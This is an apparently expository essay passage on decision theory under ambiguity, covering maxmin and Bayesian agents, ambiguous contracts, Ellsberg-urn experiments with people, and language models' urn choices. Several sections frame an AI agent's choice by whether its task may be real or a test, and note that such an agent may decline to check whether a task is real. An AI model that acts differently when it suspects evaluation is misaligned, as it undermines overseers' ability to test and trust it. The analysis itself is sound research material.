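Before the agent learns anything about the ball, the bet on red wins on red or yellow, a known chance of two thirds, and is worth 6.67 to an agent with linear utility. The bet on black wins on black or yellow, and is worth 3.33 in the worst case, where there are no yellow balls. The maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on red. But if it learns before betting that the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is between one third and 1, while the chance of red could be zero. The agent switches to black, so by its original standard it ends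 up with a bet worth 3.33 instead of 6.67. The agent would pay to place its bet before learning whether the ball is yellow.

Bayesians avoid such reversals because they satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, which gives them both dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan that looked best in advance) and consequentialism (deciding later choices only by the payoffs and uncertainty that remain). An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices violates the principle and so cannot always have both. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, describes this as a choice of two from three properties: consequentialism, dynamic consistency and freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity. Theorists have tried each of the three possible pairs.

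Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism. Their agent sticks to its plan, so it has no reason to avoid news, but its later choices depend on possibilities that it already knows did not happen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, regard this result as absurd. In a 2008 working version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, they illustrate it with a sunk cost. They change the urn problem so that yellow pays only if the agent has first made an irreversible payment. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. Its plan was to bet on red if it had paid, and otherwise on black, the colour with known odds. The payment can't be recovered and the yellow prize is out of reach, yet the agent's bet still depends on whether it paid.

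Another approach, which Siniscalchi favours, gives up dynamic consistency. The agent foresees that it will want to switch and takes this into account in its earlier choices, so it refuses the news about yellow. This is sensible given how it expects to choose later. A naive agent that didn't foresee the switch could end up with an option that was worse in every state, so both sides of the dispute reject naivety.

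The most popular approach in applications comes from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who keep consequentialism and restrict which sets of distributions an agent may hold. Their condition, published in 2003 and known as rectangularity, requires the set to contain every combination of possible probabilities for the news the agent expects and possible odds after each piece of news. The worst case in advance then combines the worst cases the agent would consider later, so the conflict disappears.

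In the ticket example, the agent becomes consistent but loses the benefit of the hedge. To satisfy the condition, the set must include a distribution in which h is 0.4 when the fair coin selects the heads ticket and 0.6 when it selects the tails ticket, so the selected ticket always has only a 0.4 chance of winning. Buying blind then has a worst case of −6 cents. The agent refuses to buy both before and after it looks, so it has no reason to keep the coin covered.

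In the urn, the chance of yellow can be anything from 0 to ⅔, and the chance of black if the ball is not yellow can be anything from ⅓ to 1. Combining these freely gives black an overall chance anywhere from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that it is exactly ⅓. The bet on "red or yellow" had a known two-thirds chance of winning, but its worst-case value is now 0. The agent plans to bet on black and does so, which removes the conflict, but it no longer makes one of Ellsberg's two choices. If it had expected to learn whether the ball was black, instead of whether it was yellow, its original set would already have met the condition. So two agents with the same evidence about the urn may need different sets because they expect different news.

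### Whether anyone should be embarrassed

Al-Najjar and Weinstein judge ambiguity aversion by Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational for someone who doesn't regret it after hearing it analysed without new facts. They think that people who like Ellsberg's choices would be embarrassed to learn that these choices commit them to honouring sunk costs or refusing free information. They also hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts, so a set of distributions that depends on earlier payments, or on which news is coming, is not a belief in any useful sense.

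Siniscalchi accepts the test but says that he himself is not embarrassed. In the urn problem, the agent values a bet on red equally with or without the news, provided it can commit to red. The news therefore does no harm in itself. The agent turns it down because staying ignorant is the only way it can commit. Siniscalchi regards a dislike of this trade-off as a preference about how to model choices, which no principle of rationality obliges others to share. He does require agents to have transitive preferences and to avoid options that are worse in every state, and he has misgivings about letting sunk costs matter.

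The test cannot settle the matter if careful people give different answers to it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the literature has failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to ambiguity, but thinks that a rational agent facing ambiguity should seek robustness, meaning choices that hold up across the possible odds. He argues that such choices properly depend on the context and can violate the usual consistency conditions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves, in their *Rejoinder* (2009), credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley with exposing a real gap in the Bayesian method, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how to form them.

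For someone designing an agent, the practical drawbacks matter more than the embarrassment, and most of them depend on whether the agent commits to a policy in advance. A maxmin AI that does so will look at any free evidence, but some of its later choices will make sense only to someone who knows the whole policy. One that reconsiders at every step may decline to check whether its task is real, a serious fault in an agent meant to be careful. The Bayesian with a bundle can also want to abandon its plan if it reasons causally within each run, although this comes from how it thinks about its other runs and not from how it updates.

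### Contracts that gain from being vague

Someone who knows that an agent judges options by their worst case can exploit this. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who pays an agent for results because she cannot observe its effort. An ambiguous contract contains several payment rules, and the agent does not know which one will apply. It judges each action by the rule that would pay it least. Both parties are risk neutral, and payments cannot be negative.

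In one of their examples, the agent has four possible actions, and success can be either result A or result B, each worth 2 to the principal.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small effort towards A | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| Small effort towards B | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| Full effort | ¾ | ½ | ½ |

The best clear contract pays 1 for either result. Full effort then leaves the agent with 1 − ¾ = ¼. Small effort also leaves it with ½ − ¼ = ¼, but the model assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so it chooses full effort. If she paid less, it would switch to small effort. She keeps 2 − 1 = 1.

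Suppose the principal promises 1.5 for one of the results without revealing which. Full effort earns ½ × 1.5 = ¾ under either rule, which just covers its cost. Small effort towards either result earns nothing if only the other one pays, so its worst case is a loss of ¼. The agent therefore chooses full effort. The principal pays ¾ on average and keeps 1.25, while the agent's gain falls from ¼ to nothing. Her threat to use either rule is credible because both cost her the same when the agent makes a full effort.

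This would not work on a risk-neutral Bayesian. If the agent gave probability w to the rule that pays for A, small effort would be worth ¾w − ¼ towards A and ¾(1 − w) − ¼ towards B. At least one of these is ⅛ or more whatever w is, so the agent would prefer small effort to full effort, which is worth 0.

Dütting and colleagues prove that, when the agent has n actions and no outcome has a negative value to the principal, the best ambiguous contract can be worth up to n − 1 times as much to her as the best clear one. If outcomes can have negative value, this ratio has no upper limit. She can also use ambiguity to get effort that no clear contract could induce. Ambiguity need not hurt the agent. In another of their examples, an ambiguous contract makes a more productive action possible, which raises the agent's gain from 0 to 0.2 and the principal's from 3 to 4.

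A vague contract is never better than a clear one if there are only two actions, or if, for any two payment rules the principal might use, one pays at least as much as the other for every result. Contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of a non-negative reward meet the second condition, since the agent always knows that the smallest share is the worst case.

### When the agent tosses a coin

The agent can also protect itself by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin to decide which of the two small efforts to make, it has a one-in-four chance of earning the 1.5 under either payment rule. Its expected gain is ⅜ − ¼ = ⅛, more than the 0 it gets from full effort. The vague contract therefore no longer induces full effort, and the principal must again pay at least 1 on average.

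Dütting and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the agent can mix its actions and values a mixture by its worst case before the random draw, then for every ambiguous contract there is a clear one that gives both parties exactly the same payoffs. The proof uses a game in which the agent picks a mixture and an opponent picks the least favourable rule among those that cost the principal the same amount. By the minimax theorem, the agent does as well moving first as moving second, so the opponent has a single best rule, which the principal can announce.

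Howard Raiffa proposed hedging with a coin in 1961 as an objection to Ellsberg's urn examples, and theorists still disagree about whether it works. The difficulty is the same as in the ticket example. Once the coin has chosen small effort towards A, the agent again faces a worst case of −¼ and would rather do something else. The toss therefore helps only an agent that will abide by it, such as an AI system that draws its action at random and carries it out without reconsidering. It would not protect a system that deliberates again after the draw.

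With enough tasks, vagueness can induce full effort from some Bayesians too. Suppose that the principal promises 1.6 for one of the two results, and that the same hidden rule covers every task. The agent thinks either rule equally likely, has the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.1x) over its total gain, and must make the same kind of effort throughout. With 16 tasks or fewer, it gambles on one kind of small effort. With 17 or more, it makes a full effort, because the risk of having worked towards the wrong result in every task outweighs the effort saved. The principal then pays 0.8 per task on average, whereas a clear promise of equal pay for either result would have to be about 0.98. Extra effort under a secret payment rule therefore does not prove that an agent has maxmin preferences. If this Bayesian can toss a coin separately in each task, it goes back to small effort, as the maxmin agent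 does.

### An evaluator who keeps the agent guessing

An evaluator can be vague in what she tells an AI about its situation as well as in how she rewards it. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) ask in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* whether a sender can gain from such vagueness when the receiver is ambiguity averse but dynamically consistent, meaning that it sticks to its plans. Nearly all earlier results relied on a receiver that abandons its plans, so they might have shown only that such a receiver is easy to exploit.

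In their example, a banking regulator designs a stress test and an investor acts on the result. Banks are equally likely to be in good or bad health. Both parties want one kind of investment if health is good. If health is bad, the regulator wants a second, safer kind, while the investor would rather speculate, but only when more than 80 per cent sure that health is bad. A test that always revealed the banks' true health would be worth 1.5 to each party if the investor followed its recommendations, but after a bad result the investor would speculate. The regulator's best clear policy is to recommend the safer investment in a quarter of the good cases as well as in all the bad ones. The investor is then no more than 80 per cent sure that health is bad and follows the recommendation, which gives the regulator a value of 1.25.

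That policy is equivalent to using a fully truthful test with probability ¾ and an uninformative one, which always recommends the safer investment, with probability ¼. The regulator can instead leave it ambiguous which test she is using. An ambiguity-averse investor gives extra weight to the uninformative test, because it is worse for the investor, and so keeps following the recommendations even if the truthful test is somewhat more likely than ¾. The regulator gains, and in such cases the investor can gain too, since both prefer the truthful test.

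Cheng and colleagues prove that the sender never gains from ambiguity if the receiver has only two actions. This matches the result for contracts and is relevant to an AI that can only proceed or ask. An evaluator might well get such an AI to ask by keeping it uncertain, but in both models she could do equally well by being clear. As shown earlier, whenever a maxmin agent chooses between two options, some Bayesian would make the same choice. If the AI has a third option, such as completing only the reversible part of a task, vagueness may give the evaluator an advantage over being clear. Dütting and colleagues' result about choosing at random covers only vague payment rules, so she may keep this advantage even if the AI can choose at random.

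### Which agents selection favours

Being open to exploitation is a disadvantage only if an agent loses more from it than it gains from caution elsewhere. Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, compare agents' results in a simulation of natural selection. They place agents on a grid of 400 randomly generated decision problems, each with its own set of probability distributions. Maxmin agents use the whole set, while expected-utility agents use one distribution picked at random from it. Another type also uses the whole set but minimises regret, the most its expected payoff could fall short of the best available under any distribution in the set. Every 50 rounds, the worst-performing tenth of the agents die, and more successful types are more likely to replace them.

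When agents face nature alone, expected-utility agents, who each act on a single distribution, mostly do best. With five or seven actions, they took over the population in the great majority of the 100 runs, even though the distribution each of them acted on was almost always wrong. With three actions, the regret minimisers won. Maxmin agents did badly in all three cases. In games with randomly chosen payoffs, maxmin agents and regret minimisers did somewhat better, but expected-utility agents were still the strongest type when there were seven actions.

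The result reversed in coordination games, where the best reply to any action is the same action. Either the maxmin agents or the regret minimisers always took over quickly. Agents with the same set and the same rule always choose alike, while expected-utility agents with different beliefs can fail to coordinate. This difference doesn't fully explain the result, because expected-utility agents still rarely survived when Galeazzi and Rich gave them all the same belief in each game. Agents that shared a belief often coordinated on a worse outcome, because they chose the action they expected others to choose. Agents with wide sets paid more attention to the payoffs. Maxmin agents and regret minimisers also helped one another, since they often chose the same action.

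These results have little bearing on the risk-averse Bayesian with a bundle. The payoffs in the simulations are units of reproductive success, and the expected-utility agents maximise their average in each problem separately, so they are neither risk averse nor concerned with a total. They also never learn. The simulations draw the true odds from the set at random, which excludes an opponent who deliberately picks the worst case or a principal who profits from vague terms. The advantage in coordination games depends on which other agents are in the population, so it is no reason for an agent working alone on a task that may or may not be real to have maxmin preferences.

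## What experiments with people show and what choices can reveal

Both accounts of caution also predict how people will choose, and economists have tested these predictions with urns like Ellsberg's. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a survey by Oechssler and Roomets of 39 such experiments. On average, slightly more than half of the subjects avoided unknown odds. Their reason is harder to establish, because several kinds of agent would make the same choice between Ellsberg's two urns.

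### Halevy's four urns

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, added two announced lotteries to Ellsberg's urns. Each of his four urns held ten balls, all red or black:

- The known urn held five of each colour.
- The unknown urn could hold any mixture.
- For the eleven-ticket urn, a ticket drawn from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, set the number of red balls.
- For the two-ticket urn, the only tickets were 0 and 10, so the balls were all one colour.

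Halevy recruited 104 people at the University of British Columbia. They chose a colour to bet on for each urn, could win 2 Canadian dollars per bet, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer then generated a random offer. If the offer was above the named price, the subject sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise kept it. The named price affected only whether the sale went ahead, so subjects had no reason to misstate it. Another 38 students followed the same procedure with $20 prizes, more training and physical draws.

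| Average price | Known urn | Unknown urn | Eleven-ticket urn | Two-ticket urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 prize | $1.06 | $0.88 | $0.93 | $0.95 |
| $20 prize | $8.37 | $6.66 | $7.25 | $7.74 |

Of the 142 subjects, 23 named the same price for all three urns with announced odds, as the reduction of compound lotteries requires, and 22 of those 23 also named that price for the unknown urn. Of the other 119, only 6 valued the known and unknown urns equally. If reducing compound lotteries were unrelated to valuing the known and unknown urns equally, only four or five people would be expected to do both. Seventeen subjects named exactly half the prize for every urn, perhaps only because it is a round number, but the link between the two behaviors remained significant when Halevy left them out.

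Halevy then matched the subjects to theories by how they priced the three urns with announced odds, and used the price of the unknown urn only to distinguish expected utility from maxmin.

| Theory | Predicted prices | Subjects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, single draw | all announced urns equal, unknown urn equal too | 25 | 18% |
| Maxmin | all announced urns equal, unknown urn lower | 1 | 1% |
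| Bundling | prices fall (or rise) steadily from the known urn to the two-ticket urn | 58 | 41% |
| Segal's decision weights | known and two-ticket urns equal, eleven-ticket urn different | 58 | 41% |

These shares are less certain than they look, because a third of the subjects ranked the announced urns in an order that no theory predicts. Halevy assigned these subjects to the nearest theory, assuming they had made small errors. But the sorting did predict something new, since the price of the unknown urn also fitted the assigned theory for 90 of the 116 subjects in the two large groups.

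Only one of the 142 participants behaved as Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of the maxmin rule predicts. Halevy points out that other versions of the rule, which theorists derive without announced lotteries, make no prediction about the ticket urns, so his results don't count against them.

The bundling account fits about two fifths of the subjects, and the discounts are about the right size. A square-root agent that expected two draws from each urn, with a $20 prize on each draw, would price each bet at $7.29 for the known urn, $6.32 for the eleven-ticket urn and $5.00 for the two-ticket urn. The 12 subjects in the $20 round whose prices fully fitted the account gave average prices of $7.88, $5.83 and $5.50. But Halevy's subjects faced only one draw from each urn, so the account holds only if they carried over a habit from bundles. A smooth ambiguity agent that applied its concave function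 to announced lotteries would also produce the same ranking without a bundle.

The prices set by subjects who fit Segal's theory contradict the bundling account. In the $20 round, these subjects priced the two-ticket urn at $8.57 on average, close to the known urn's $8.85 and well above the unknown urn's $7.22. A risk-averse Bayesian that thinks in bundles never ranks the two-ticket urn above the unknown one, whatever its prior. The subjects would have looked like maxmin agents if they had not also priced the eleven-ticket urn low, at $7.57.

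### Whether the aversion is a failure of arithmetic

Halevy attributed Ellsberg's pattern to a failure to reduce compound lotteries. If so, people who are good at probability should show the pattern less. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido tested this in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015) with 115 students in Paris, 75 of them from an elite engineering school. The prize was €50, and the urns resembled Halevy's but held two balls each.

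| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced compound lotteries | 23 of 142 | 17 of 115 |
| Of these, valued known and unknown odds differently | 1 (4%) | 4 (24%) |
| Valued known and unknown odds equally | 28 of 142 | 30 of 115 |
| Of these, failed to reduce compound lotteries | 6 (21%) | 17 (57%) |

The link between reducing compound lotteries and treating known and unknown odds alike is still there but much weaker. Only four people reduced compound lotteries and still treated unknown odds differently. All of them were engineers who disliked unknown odds. The engineers were also less likely than the other students to value known and unknown odds equally (20 per cent against 37.5 per cent). So some people who handle announced probabilities correctly still avoid unknown ones, as a maxmin agent would. There may have been more than four such people, because subjects counted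 as reducing only if they gave four separate bets the same value to the nearest euro.

In another experiment with 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues compared two kinds of announced two-stage lottery with simple lotteries that had the same overall odds. When the first stage settled the outcome, as in the two-ticket urn, subjects valued the two-stage lottery at an average of €0.66 less than the simple one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the first stage left some risk for the second, the average discount was about €1.87. The bundling account predicts a larger discount for the first kind, because that kind makes several bets most likely to win or lose together.

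Later studies have mostly confirmed that ambiguity aversion and compound risk aversion go together. *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion* (Wu, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) lists nine that found a large correlation. In one of them, by Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, the correlation was 0.86 after correcting for measurement error. But a correlation alone cannot show whether either aversion causes the other.

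Wu and colleagues taught 65 students in Hamburg to reduce compound lotteries and taught 65 others some Dutch grammar. They then asked each student what known chance of winning would be as good as a bet on one colour, and what chance would be as good as a bet on the other. The two answers add up to 100 per cent for someone who doesn't mind unknown odds, so the amount by which they fall short measures aversion to ambiguity.

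| Average shortfall, in percentage points | Taught grammar | Taught to reduce lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Announced lottery, colours treated alike | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Announced lottery, colours treated differently | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| Envelope of unknown composition | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| Price of an unfamiliar share in Hong Kong | 26.2 | 21.4 |

The lesson removed most aversion to announced lotteries but had no significant effect on aversion to unknown odds. The correlation between aversion to the unknown envelope and aversion to the symmetric lottery fell from 0.64 to about zero. Wu and colleagues infer that people who cannot work out the odds of a two-stage lottery treat it as ambiguous, and stop doing so once they can.

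If bundling caused both aversions, the lesson should have affected them alike, because the spread in the odds would cause aversion whether or not anyone announced it. On average, the students who learned to reduce lotteries came close to the maxmin pattern, with little aversion to announced lotteries and much more to unknown odds. A defender of the bundling account could reply that the students learned to override a habit only where they had numbers to calculate with. Students who have just learned a calculation may also feel that the experimenter expects them to use it.

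The effect of teaching isn't settled either. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Halevy taught people to reduce compound lotteries, and only 20 to 30 per cent of the participants still treated known and unknown odds differently afterwards.

### Bets on two draws

A direct test of the bundling account would let people bet on the same colour in several draws from one urn and check whether they gave up more for known odds as the number of draws rose. Kuzmics and colleagues describe two experiments that also used repeated draws, but with bets for which the unknown urn is the better choice.

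Yang and Yao offered two urns of red and white balls, one with equal numbers of each colour and one with unknown proportions. Subjects chose an urn, drew twice with replacement, and won one prize if the first ball was white and another if the second was red. If p is the share of white balls, the chance of winning both prizes is p(1 − p), which is never more than the known urn's one quarter. Whatever its composition, the unknown urn therefore pays the same on average as the known one with no more spread, so a risk-averse person should choose it. Depending on the treatment, 27 to 52 per cent of subjects made choices that neither expected utility nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion could explain.

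Jabarian and Lazarus asked subjects to choose between a known urn and an unknown one, and paid a single prize if two balls drawn from the chosen urn were the same colour. If p is the share of balls of one colour, the chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 for the known urn and at least 0.5 for the unknown one, rising to 0.68 if 80 per cent of the unknown urn's balls are one colour. Yet 55 per cent of subjects chose the known urn.

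The subjects were not reasoning like the Bayesian with a bundle, because anyone who had worked out how two draws from the same urn combine would not have made these choices. They were not maxmin agents either, because the unknown urn is at least as good under every distribution they might consider. A habit of avoiding unknown odds fits the choices better. People may have learned such a habit from bundles, as Halevy and Feltkamp suggest, but it would have to be crude enough to operate even where the reason for it favors the unknown urn.

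### Raiffa's coin

People who avoid the unknown urn could remove the unknown odds themselves with the fair coin that Raiffa proposed in 1961, betting on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If p is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. With the coin, the unknown urn is as good as the known one. If the known urn held 49 balls of the winning colour instead of 50, the toss would be strictly better, and nobody who accepted this reasoning would choose the known urn.

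### Why a randomising agent looks Bayesian

The coin also makes it harder to infer preferences from choices. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that an agent following Wald's approach to statistical decisions always chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under some prior, even if its preferences are quite different. This includes agents that use Wald's worst-case rule.

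In the three-option problem, each plan can be written as a pair of numbers, its chance of winning if the task is real and its chance if the task is a test. The real option is (1, 0), the test option is (0, 1), and a device that works with known chance c is (c, c). The agent can reach any point on the straight line between the real and test options, including (½, ½), by randomising between them.

If c is below one half, tossing a coin beats the device in both states, so an agent that avoids dominated plans rejects the device. If c is above one half, a maxmin agent and a Bayesian with p = ½ both take the device. The agent's choice therefore can't show that it isn't Bayesian, whatever the value of c.

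The general argument is geometric. The plans open to an agent that can randomise form a convex set, since the agent can mix any two of them. If no available plan is better than the chosen one in every state, a flat surface through the chosen plan separates the available plans from those that would be better in every state. The equation of this surface gives each state a weight of zero or more. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 produces a probability distribution under which the chosen plan has the highest expected utility. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved under weak conditions that the plans that are best for some prior form an essentially complete class, which means that for any plan outside the class, some plan inside it does at least as well in every state.

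The prior that fits the agent's choices may change with the options. Suppose a maxmin agent can choose at random and its range for p is 0.2 to 0.8. If the real and test options both pay 1, it chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Only a Bayesian with p = ½ would be willing to do the same. If the real option pays 3 and the test option pays 1, the maxmin agent takes the real option with probability ¼, which guarantees an average of 0.75 in either state. Only a Bayesian with p = ¼ would be willing to do that.

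The agent's two choices would seem to reveal two priors to an observer who saw both. But if the observer pays for only one choice, picked at random, and the agent plans the two together, it will take the test option in the first problem and toss a fair coin in the second. This plan fits p = ¼ in both problems. Kuzmics made this point for sets of problems in an earlier version of the paper, *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty*. If an agent can pick its acts by an objective random device, no experiment can test more than whether it evaluates objective lotteries by expected utility.

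The equivalence therefore holds for an agent that

- has a random device with known odds, or an experimenter whose payment method supplies one;
- applies expected utility to known odds;
- judges a random plan by its chances in each state, before the draw, and then carries it out;
- plans everything in the experiment as one decision.

In markets, too, the timing of choices can affect whether they reveal ambiguity aversion. A maxmin investor who knows the price of an asset may refuse to either buy or sell over a wide range of prices, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, show that this evidence disappears when investors submit limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which they will trade, because some expected-utility maximiser could always have placed the same orders as an ambiguity-averse investor.

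### Whether people value the coin

People may not see tossing a coin to choose a colour as a hedge. If they picture the toss first and the bet afterwards, they still end up betting on a single colour at unknown odds. A maxmin agent that thinks this way, and puts the probability of each colour between 0.2 and 0.8, values the coin-toss plan at only 0.2, the same as either bet.

The experiments support the reply. Halevy let his subjects choose their colours, so they could have tossed a coin, yet most priced the unknown urn below the known one. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the students who learned grammar valued a bet on either colour of the unknown envelope, on average, the same as a known chance of about 39 per cent. The experimenters paid for one bet picked at random, so a student who chose to bet on both colours would have won half the time when one of those two bets was picked.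 The students seem to have judged each bet separately.

Even people who deliberately choose at random aren't necessarily hedging. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, trace deliberate randomising to three sources: indifference, hedging, and being unable to rank the options. They find that choices that don't fit expected utility often don't fit more flexible models of complete preferences either. Neither the maxmin model nor the Bayesian one describes a person who can't rank two options, because both assume that an agent can rank any pair.

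### A hedge that needs no coin

Kuzmics and his co-authors gave people the hedge without asking them to toss anything. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow, and a correct bet paid $10. Before the bet took effect, a monitor drew two balls from the unknown box, replacing each one, and showed them to everyone. Each subject chose in advance a bet for each of the four possible results: green-green, green-yellow, yellow-green and yellow-yellow.

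The order of the colours in a mixed result works as a fair coin. If ω is the share of green balls, green-yellow and yellow-green both have probability ω(1 − ω). Someone who bets on green after green-yellow and on yellow after yellow-green therefore wins half the time in these cases, whatever ω is. Betting on white after both wins only 49 per cent of the time. The advantage of the hedge over the whole experiment is

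ω(1 − ω) × (1 − 0.98) = 0.02 × ω(1 − ω),

which is positive unless all the balls in the unknown box are the same colour. A plan to bet on white after both mixed results is thus dominated. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that betting on white after any two or more of the four results is dominated as well. The maxmin rule, the smooth ambiguity model and variational preferences all rule out dominated plans, as does expected utility.

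Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose dominated plans. Thirteen of them chose the same plan, which was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after a mixed result. The other nine subjects chose plans that some Bayesian could choose. Nobody chose a plan that was undominated but not Bayesian, the kind that could have supported the standard models of ambiguity aversion. Of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have chosen white without seeing any draws, so the same attitude probably explains their choices here and the choices people make in Ellsberg's original problem. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that these models are probably not the best explanation even of Ellsberg's own results.

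The sample is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of dominated plans runs from 46 to 83 per cent. The most popular plan was also a mistake that cost subjects little money. Since ω(1 − ω) is at most ¼, the hedge would have raised the chance of winning by no more than half a percentage point, worth 5 cents. Subjects might have noticed the mistake if white had been a much worse bet.

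But the habit of thinking in bundles can explain this result. Suppose a square-root Bayesian with a uniform prior over ω wrongly imagines that its final bet will cover two draws, with a prize for each. After a mixed result, betting on green or yellow has an expected utility of 0.824 and betting on white has 0.839, so it bets on white. After two greens, betting on green has an expected utility of about 1.15, so it bets on green, and after two yellows it bets on yellow for the same reason. Thirteen of the 27 subjects chose this plan. However, the explanation requires people to mistake a single draw for several, and a maxmin agent that was also risk averse could make the same mistake.

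### Choices that would separate the two agents

An observer can tell the two agents apart with four choices that use the same unreliable device, which works 48 per cent of the time. In the table, the chance p is the same for both tasks, and neither agent can choose at random. The Bayesian has a uniform prior over p and square-root utility over its total. The maxmin agent has linear utility and a range for p of 0.2 to 0.8.

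| Choice | Bayesian takes | Maxmin agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| One task | real or test option (0.50 against 0.48) | device (0.48 against 0.20) |
| Two tasks, same option in both, device runs separately for each | device (0.825 against 0.805) | device (0.96 against 0.40) |
| Two tasks, same option in both, a single run of the device settles both | real or test option (0.805 against 0.679) | device (0.96 against 0.40) |
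| Two tasks, device runs separately, agent may take the real option once and the test option once | one of each (0.902 against 0.825) | one of each (1 against 0.96) |

The two agents choose differently when there is only one task and when one run of the device settles both tasks. The single task is the weaker test because it distinguishes the agents only if the agent being tested believes that nothing else depends on its choice. When one run settles every task, no risk-averse Bayesian prefers the device to both other options, however many tasks it imagines.

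The observer should offer the three options together, use a new unknown for each of the four choices, and pay for one choice picked at random. The agent then can't hedge one choice with another or add up their payoffs. The agent also shouldn't be able to use a coin of its own, because the maxmin agent would toss it to choose between the real and test options in the single task, win half the time, and look like a Bayesian with p = ½.

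An agent that took the device in all four cases would fit neither account. It would resemble the people in Yang and Yao's experiment who chose known odds even when betting once each way made the unknown odds safer.

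## How AI systems act when a task may or may not be real

Researchers have offered language models bets like Ellsberg's, and the models nearly always choose the urn with known odds. They may be ambiguity averse, but a model could also choose this way because it expects the unknown urn to hold fewer balls of the winning colour, or because it is indifferent and always breaks the tie the same way.

### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

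Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve language models sixteen questions from psychology experiments. One question repeats Ellsberg's choice between the known and unknown urns, once for each colour. The researchers put both choices in one prompt, told the model to treat them as separate, and ran the prompt 100 times. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the typical human answers in every run.

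The four models did not agree like this on any of the other five questions about preferences. On loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always answered as expected utility theory prescribes, while the other two usually did not.

The bets covered both colours, so a low estimate of one colour cannot explain the result. But the two urns offered the same prize, so an indifferent Bayesian might also choose the known urn 100 times out of 100. The experiment shows that the models are consistent, but not that they would give up anything for known odds. The models may also have learned the usual human answer from the many texts that discuss Ellsberg. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback partly explains why larger and newer models answer preference questions more like people do. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current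 ones may behave differently.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. In one prompt, the known urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn holds 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and a red ball from either urn wins $30. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, much more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral.

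Only a red ball won, so a model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn would make the same choices as an ambiguity-averse one. But the results count against Halevy and Feltkamp's bundling account, which requires a concave utility function. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, its choices between gambles with known odds fitted an almost linear utility function, yet it still substantially preferred the known urn.

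| Possible reason for choosing the known urn | Bini and colleagues | Tak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate of the winning colour | ruled out | possible |
| Indifference and a fixed way of breaking ties | possible | possible |
| Risk aversion over several imagined bets | possible | unlikely for Qwen3-4B |
| Ambiguity aversion | possible | possible |

A slightly larger prize on the unknown urn, offered for both colours, would rule out the first two explanations.

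The choice of statistical method can also hide ambiguity aversion. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. In its model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(αη), where η is the option's expected utility and α is the agent's sensitivity to it. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the best option more reliably. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. He varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found that it had a structured effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

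He does not present this as a test of ambiguity aversion, because his formula assumes that the agent is trying to maximise expected utility. The problem of the real, test and coin options shows why this matters. The formula gives the coin option a chance of

e^(α/2) / [e^(α/2) + e^(αp) + e^(α(1−p))],

which is never more than one third, because the last two terms always add up to at least twice the first. For an agent that takes the coin every time, the best fit is therefore either α = 0 or p = ½ with any α. From these choices alone, a perfectly consistent ambiguity-averse agent would look the same as one choosing at random.

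Helzner also found that choices under uncertainty reveal little about an agent's beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Adding choices with known odds identifies the utilities in principle, but at realistic sample sizes it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1 per cent.

### How the question affects the answer

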